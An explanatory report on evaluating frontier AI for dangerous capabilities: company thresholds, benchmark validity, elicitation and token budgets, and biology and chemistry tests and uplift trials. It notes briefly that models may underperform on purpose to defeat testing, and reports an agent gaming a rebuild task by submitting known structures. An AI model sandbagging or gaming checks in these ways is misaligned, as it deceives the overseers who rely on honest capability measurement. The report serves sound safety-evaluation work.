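In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold when it creates a new kind of threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), new ones (CB-2), and automated research.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
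|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a known or new one without human intervention | Not stated |
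| Anthropic CB-2 | Teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and using a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Attackers in general | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | No human, or one who supplies only a goal | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack | Not stated |
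| OpenAI High, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers | The equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them | Their work in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical, AI self-improvement | No human needed | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for months | Progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic, AI research | No human needed, in the first case | Replacing all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Progress without significant AI help |

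The two companies describe similar dangers in biology, but a result under one company's threshold doesn't necessarily apply to the other's. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a known threat, while CB-1 also covers using it and requires the potential for catastrophic damage, so a model could plausibly cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing CB-1.

Most of these definitions are qualitative. OpenAI's requires that a novice get "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic's requires "significant" help, but neither company specifies how many more people would have to succeed. In cyber security, "reasonably hardened" and "many" are similarly open to interpretation. Two careful teams could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

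The thresholds for AI research contain more numbers, but those also need interpretation. Anthropic acknowledged that the wording of version 3.0 could mean either doubled AI progress or doubled researcher productivity. The current version specifies progress and gives an example. If computation and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubled progress means two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold. Doubling research effort wouldn't necessarily produce that. Anthropic must also judge whether the increase plausibly comes from automation rather than from other causes, such as hiring more people.

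Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that they may differ a great deal over what makes a good one. Relying on arguments avoids tying a decision to a benchmark that may be obsolete in six months. But developers also lose the protection that a decision rule gives against wishful thinking, so Anthropic wants third parties to judge the arguments.

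Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, the points at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

Definitions can also fall behind the models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still reported that OpenAI's latest Critical model had met the April 2025 definition.

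### Whether a test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

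These percentages are approximate because agreement between reviewers who read the same paper was only moderate. The review covers academic work published up to 2024, not the private tests companies use for dangerous abilities. Those tests may be better, but outsiders have less opportunity to check them.

The review's worked example is GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics word problems, which its makers recommended for probing a model's informal reasoning. To solve a problem, a model has to understand the story, find the right steps and do the arithmetic. A model that reasons well could still lose the point through a slip in multiplication. A model could also get the right answer despite reasoning badly, because the problem was in its training data, and models do score markedly lower on new questions of the same type. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid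 as a test of school mathematics, but not when people read its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

The same gap can appear in a safety test. A set of virology questions may be a good measure of knowledge about viruses, but a high score isn't enough evidence that a model would help a novice make a weapon. The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger ones. Similarly, questions drawn from biology exams will mostly concern experiments that went as planned.

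*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to check for this statistically. The simplest version treats each score as the product of a hidden ability and the benchmark's dependence on it, plus an error:

score = loading × ability + error

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a test of weapons-related chemistry ranked models in exactly the same order as a general knowledge exam, its makers would have little reason to believe it measured anything specific to weapons.

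### Domains as sectors of use

"Domain" can also mean a sector in which people use AI, such as medicine or finance. In these sectors the harm usually comes from ordinary use, so the actor in the threat model is a nurse or a bank clerk who trusts a wrong answer. Testers still have to decide which errors matter. Suppose 100 of a bank's payments are fraudulent, and its model flags 300 payments, including 90 of the frauds. Its recall, the share of frauds it finds, is 90%, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 30%. These figures may be fine if a clerk can clear a false alarm in a minute, but they would be unacceptable for a medical test if every positive result led to surgery.

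No single benchmark can serve all these purposes. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations that want to design their own tests. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to produce an assessment, the "TEVV-Athlon". The assessment puts the AI system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, the units that relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. But two hospitals that each design their own assessment may have no common score to compare.

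An earlier NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests applications at three levels: model testing, red teaming and field testing. In model testing, the application answers a fixed set of prompts. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes this as a way to confirm claimed abilities. A developer's threat model can include only harms that somebody has thought of. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the NIST official Przybocki argues that human testers can also reveal previously unknown effects.

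Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used harmless tasks as proxies for risks. In "TV Spoilers", an application had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. "Meal Planner" tested whether an application respected a user's dietary needs, which represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. "Pathfinder" used travel advice to test for confident false statements.

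The pilot showed that the three levels can give very different pictures of the same application. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of them, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

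Each application did worst at a different level. Running only the fixed prompts would have made the travel application look almost free of risk, and would not have shown that the television application did worst with ordinary users. The scores don't support ranking the three applications, because each had a different task. Some of the variation within a row may also come from how the levels were measured. The fixed test for Meal Planner had eight prompts, all about one menu of hamburgers and hot dogs, and the human testers' questionnaires counted only towards the other two levels. NIST says it still has to develop a way to treat uncertainty.

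Even with such everyday tasks, the people marking the conversations often couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. They answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 annotations that considered this question, or about one in seven.

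## Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, but it may also fail because the prompt was unclear, it had no way to run the code it wrote or it ran out of tokens. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to rule out these other causes and bring out any ability the model has. Testers who skip this step can wrongly conclude that a model is safe when it failed only because the test was poorly set up.

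### What testers can adjust

Prompts are the easiest part of a test to change. A model may misread an ambiguous instruction, or give the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects, and a tester who reads the transcripts can fix both problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria but allows them to vary the prompts. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do.

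An agent's performance also depends on its tools and scaffolding. A model that writes an attack program but can't run it gets no error messages to help fix it. On long tasks, the record of the agent's work can outgrow the model's context, so some scaffolding uses compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier steps and continues from the summary. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Higher effort usually raises scores, but the amount varies between domains.

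Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model itself. A tester can train the model on solved examples until it follows the format of a task or stops refusing. This is appropriate when the threat being tested involves attackers who have the weights, since they could fine-tune the model too. But the training may also teach the model something it didn't know, and then the score no longer describes the model the developer plans to release.

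Safeguards can lower a capability score too. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions in a chemistry test and answers 60% of the others correctly. Its score is 42%, although it might have reached 60% without the refusals. A developer can test a version that never had refusal training. An outside tester without access to one has to try jailbreaks, which may work on only some of the questions. The International Network wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, why, and which jailbreaks they tried. Readers can use these records to tell when two scores aren't comparable, but not to work out what a model would have scored without refusals. None of these adjustments will necessarily work on a model that underperforms on purpose.

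### Separate items for tuning and reporting

Each new prompt gives the tester another chance of a high score by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. The standard error of each score is about 6.5 points, and if the 20 scores vary independently, the highest will average about 42%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's success rate by about 12 points on average. The scores won't be fully independent, because hard questions tend to stay hard whatever the prompt, so luck alone will usually add less. However, a tester who reads the failures and writes hints into the prompt can inflate the score further, because the hints fit those particular questions.

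To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap:

- An exploratory set of 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers.
- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30% of the items, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning and which alone produces the reported result.

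Setting items aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 items might leave 25 for the evaluation set, and a score near 50% on 25 items has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The split percentages are only a rule of thumb, because tuning depends on the number of items rather than their share of the benchmark. A benchmark with thousands of items can therefore keep most of them for the final score.

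### One attempt or several

Testers often let a model try each task several times and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 succeed. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The single-attempt rate is 0.2. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 0.67, but it tends to come out too low when the 0.2 is itself an estimate from a few attempts.

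The higher number fits an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and loses little when one fails, such as someone trying out an attack on their own copy of a program. The lower number fits someone who has only one chance or can't tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a novice with five different laboratory procedures, one of them correct. An attack on a live network falls between the two, because the attacker can see what works but each failure may alert the defenders.

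### What larger budgets reveal

A model may also need more tokens within a single attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with Irregular, a security company, and published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation gave older and newer models a selection of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and they gained more from them than older models did.

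Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or about five percentage points more per doubling. A gain of that size could take a model across a capability threshold, at an average cost of only about $10 per attempt. However, the samples were too small to give precise success rates, and hacking may benefit unusually from larger budgets because an agent can check whether an attack has worked.

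McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also studied other domains in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, they used existing AISI results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

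They used three simple methods to get more out of the models. First, they raised the limit to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt (50 million and 100 million for the hacking tests). Second, they used compaction whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Third, on the five main benchmarks, they let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though a separate program stopped the model if it kept repeating an answer. In half of the attempts, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it was told whether the answer was right or how many points it had earned. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

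| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from more tokens | Gain from more answers | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
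| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The last two columns compare two ways of using the same total number of tokens. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the last three columns count an answer as a success if it scored above the median. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. All figures are averages over six models. The gains on FrontierMath, which had only 12 problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by nearly as much as their averages.

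McFadyen and colleagues report that in the hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at the limit on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at the limit, while the oldest had stalled early and the newest had levelled off near the top.

The small gains in software depend on the starting point. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers measured from the top of the usual range of token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens and finds that raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. So most of the improvement comes within the range that some evaluators already allow, and a tester at the bottom of that range would miss it. Readers often can't tell which limit a test used, since 42 of the 61 published sources that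 McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks didn't give one.

The study also found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Reductions in token use were less consistent. A comparison at a small budget can therefore understate how much a new model has improved. The best set-up can also change. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so a method that suited older models may understate the ability of newer ones.

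All of these results come from one simple kind of scaffolding. Specialised software might raise the scores further, including on HealthBench, where extra tokens made almost no difference.

### Curves in place of single scores

AISI proposes that evaluators report ability as a curve of score against test-time compute. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound. The institute illustrates this with time horizons, defined here as the length of hacking task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the leading models, the time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

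Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Across AISI's hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, the smallest number of tokens any agent needed rose roughly in step with the time a human would take. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Curves are harder to compare than single scores, because one model may lead at a small budget and another at a large one. In a note from July 2026, METR sets out ways to reduce a curve to a number. It writes s(x) for the score an agent reaches after spending x, which may be money, tokens or time. The main options are:

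| Measure | What it gives | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x) for one chosen x | Misses any gains beyond x |
| Score at the plateau | s(x) where the curve flattens | Has no value if the curve keeps rising |
| Spending at a fixed score | The smallest x that reaches a chosen score | Has no finite value if the agent never reaches it |
| Returns to spending | The slope of the curve | Hard to state as one number if the slope keeps changing |
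| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same money | Has no finite value if the agent wins at every budget |

METR generally doesn't recommend one measure over another. For a safety test, the choice can depend on the threat model. If the threat model states how much the attacker can spend, testers can use the score at that level of spending. If a company has a capability threshold, the cost of reaching it may be more useful, because testers can then track how that cost falls from one model to the next.

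METR's note also describes a problem with the curves. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so its score after the first million tokens of a long run may differ from its score in a test limited to a million tokens. Ideally, agents should know their budget and how the tester will score them, though METR says it's unclear how much difference this makes.

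### Where to stop

Nobody has settled how much a tester should spend when scores are still rising. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it's gaining less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which they estimate from the last doubling:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

If a score rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling, the rate is about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the test ended too early to find the model's limit. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or the scaffolding may have stopped it from making progress.

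Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total money spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. This falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Stopping at the lowest point is a poor rule for a safety test, though it avoids waste. An attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay far more than the lowest average cost, and the tasks that models solve late include some of the hardest.

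AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. It is also trying to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. The budgets may have to be very large. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI, models write their own versions of existing programs. One recent model got further than its predecessors, on work that would take an engineer weeks, but it needed up to a billion tokens.

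Until there's a better rule, testers can set the limit according to the resources of the attacker in their threat model, and publish the slope of the curve at that limit along with the score. A developer has a much stronger case for ruling out a danger if the curve has flattened well below the threshold than if it is still rising towards it.

### Old models in academic research

Academic papers are another source of evidence about what AI can do, but many test old models or leave out the settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of them, they compared the best model in the paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

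The model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. In early 2026, the most common model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when they ran their tests. The researchers assumed that testing usually took place six months before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption, although the typical gap could be larger than 3.52 points because papers that give dates may be more careful in other ways.

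Papers often omit the settings used to test a model. Among 524 full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Of the papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% stated whether the models had access to any. Small losses from wrong settings can also compound. If a tester gets nine settings slightly wrong, and each mistake alone would cut performance by 10%, the model retains only 39% of its performance, assuming the losses are independent.

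About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. In fields where Gringras and Salahshoor expected a comparison with human performance, 8.9% of papers used models at least 12 points behind, had weak or poorly reported elicitation, and made a general claim about AI without a human comparison.

The researchers didn't repeat any of the tests, so the audit doesn't show that these papers reached the wrong conclusions. They expected papers with negative findings to use models further behind the best ones but found no clear sign of this, so old models alone may not explain the negative findings. Even so, a developer should treat a paper reporting that "AI" failed at a dangerous task as evidence about a new model only if the paper's models and settings were close to the developer's own.

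### When elicitation overstates the risk

A developer could object, with some justification, that hardly anyone uses a chatbot with 50 million tokens, hundreds of answers and a judge to identify the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A patient who asked for ten answers to a medical question would have no reliable way to pick the best.

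Feedback can inflate a score in the same way. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. About 16 points came from feedback that real users could rarely give, because they usually don't know the answers to the expert questions they ask.

In hacking, a score based on many attempts with immediate feedback may be quite realistic, because an attacker can usually see whether the program broke. In biology, finding out whether advice was right can take a laboratory experiment and several weeks, so the same method would make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is.

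The International Network accepts that elicitation doesn't always have to find the upper limit. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how good its first answer is at normal settings, while a government worried about a well-funded group of hackers needs the high-budget result. A developer that relies only on heavily elicited scores might restrict a model that few people could misuse, and keep it from doctors or security staff who would benefit from it. But ordinary settings change over time, because a budget that only a large organisation can afford this year may be affordable for an individual once token prices fall. Testers can report both results at little extra cost, since the log of a long attempt already contains the model's first answer.

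## Biological and chemical risk

By 2025, the best language models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, including tests on troubleshooting experiments. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with access to such models didn't complete a series of laboratory tasks more often than novices with only the internet. The results can differ because written tests and laboratory work require different skills. Testers also use several methods that fall between these two in realism.

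### Knowledge questions

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions written by experts. WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the public Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, gives the model a question and four options. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the scoring program takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't need to write one. The models tested this way scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

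Guessing inflates these scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

On that assumption, the lowest-scoring model knew about 45% of the answers and the highest-scoring one about 71%. Even a perfect score would leave much of what a novice needs untested, because someone in a laboratory doesn't have four options to choose from and may not know what to ask. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model would give harmful help in a conversation.

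Many biology questions no longer help testers tell models apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study published by the research organisation RAND, used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. In a common form of the theory,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

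A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%. If the question's difficulty is four units below the model's ability, the same improvement raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which they expect to be relevant to real-world risks. An average over a whole benchmark can hide such gains because it includes questions that every model already gets right.

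### DualChem and the link between risk and refusal

Most harmful chemistry starts with questions that aren't openly harmful. A student and a would-be poisoner might both ask how to purify a product, and the right answer would be the same for both. Scale AI and CAISSI built DualChem's 600 questions around this ambiguity. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and the handling of information. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject.

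*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. These people roughly match the kind of person described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but they only answered questions and didn't have to make anything.

The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. Their severity ratings for different scenarios agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

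A model may be right to answer a question it has flagged, since most people who ask about purification are probably chemists with ordinary reasons. The more serious problem is that refusals weren't concentrated on the most dangerous questions, so making such a model refuse more often could block a lot of legitimate chemistry while stopping few of the dangerous requests.

### Troubleshooting and planning

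In a troubleshooting test, a model has to explain why an experiment failed. The experts who write the questions usually include the relevant facts and use the correct technical terms, but a novice may do neither. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason high scores on such tests don't translate into help for beginners, who may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers can miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of everyday work. The BioBasicsBench tasks are more realistic, but somebody has already done the experiment and recorded the data before the model receives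 them.

In a planning task, the agent must decide what to do next. These tasks rarely have one right answer, so experts either grade each plan or write criteria in advance. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) takes the second approach, using 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agent receives the information the scientists had at the time and must choose the next step. Its score is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that its answer meets, and the criteria are based on the laboratory's actual decision.

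GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This matters for the threat model because an expert could supply such a hint but a novice probably couldn't.

These scores may understate what the agents can do. A sensible plan loses points if it differs from the one the laboratory chose, and Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model solved too easily. The scores are also imprecise. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, Astra's 95% interval runs from 34% to 48%. Gamow Labs, the company that published the benchmark, wrote the tasks and ran the tests itself.

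### Agents with biological software

Biologists increasingly use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models can help both experts and less experienced people use these tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that agents may increasingly coordinate several tools across a project, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. To test this ability, evaluators give an agent a computer, some data and a goal, and a program scores the result.

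ABC-Bench has three tasks on assembling DNA, and agents outscored the median human expert on all of them. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that the models applied established methods at an expert level but did worse when they had to devise something new. SecureBio also advises caution about the human scores, because the PhD biologists differed in motivation and coding ability. Every task involved programming in Python, so a biologist could score low despite knowing the relevant biology.

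In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can rebuild biological tools as well as use them. Some developers publish a paper about a tool but keep the code private, either to protect its commercial value or to keep it from people who might misuse it. The test gave four agents either the abstract or the full text of such a paper, along with training data and 12 hours on one GPU, but no internet access.

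The researchers chose three tools. One is an unnamed commercial program that designs drug-like molecules. ProteinMPNN proposes sequences for proteins of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein shapes. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one measure from the original publication and divided the result by the original tool's score, so 100% means that the two did equally well. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper:

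| Agent | Commercial molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (by looking up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Three of the four agents did better than ProteinMPNN's own training code, which reached 89% when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same type of GPU.

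GPT-5.6 Sol's high score for RFdiffusion3 is misleading because the agent submitted a table of known structures instead of building a tool that generates proteins. Between 86 and 98% of its outputs nearly matched entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempts, but almost all of its proteins lacked a structural feature found in 98 of 100 proteins from the original tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count no attempt as a clear success. However, the original training code scored 0% when given the same 12 hours, so the agents may have failed because they had too little time.

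Some of the success may come from memory, because ProteinMPNN's code has been public since 2022. An automated judge found signs that agents were recalling details in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 at the commercial tool. The commercial tool therefore gives better evidence that an agent can work from a description. However, the measure was easy to meet, because it checked only whether a molecule was chemically valid, not whether it would do anything in the body.

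Giving agents the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2%, so publishing only an abstract would have given limited protection. Keeping the training data private might protect a tool better, but this experiment didn't test this because every agent received the data.

### Trials with people

All these tests leave out the person in the threat model. In an uplift trial, volunteers stand in for that person and are randomly assigned to work either with a model or with the resources they would otherwise have. Random assignment means that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. The researchers still have to choose the volunteers, decide what the comparison group may use and whether the model's safeguards should be on, and set a main measure of success before they see any results.

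*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the comparison group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Safeguards seem to have hindered participants little, as 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm.

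The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a novice could have been more accurate on a written task just by copying more of what the model wrote. Copying isn't enough in laboratory work, where someone has to carry out the procedure.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues studied that step in the largest public trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to language models before being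 assigned to a group.

Together, the five tasks were a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

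The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the study's two funders and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The main measure was whether people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the model group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and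 62.5%, a significant difference, but this comparison is less reliable because people whose work is going badly may be more likely to stop coming.

### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the central sequence, so one more success in the model group would have made the two groups' success rates almost identical, and two more would have put the model group ahead. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, about 17% would succeed with one at the upper end of the interval.

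This result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable half of all novices to complete the work. It doesn't rule out that the models doubled the success rate, so a company that had promised to add protections in that case couldn't have used the result to decide whether to add them.

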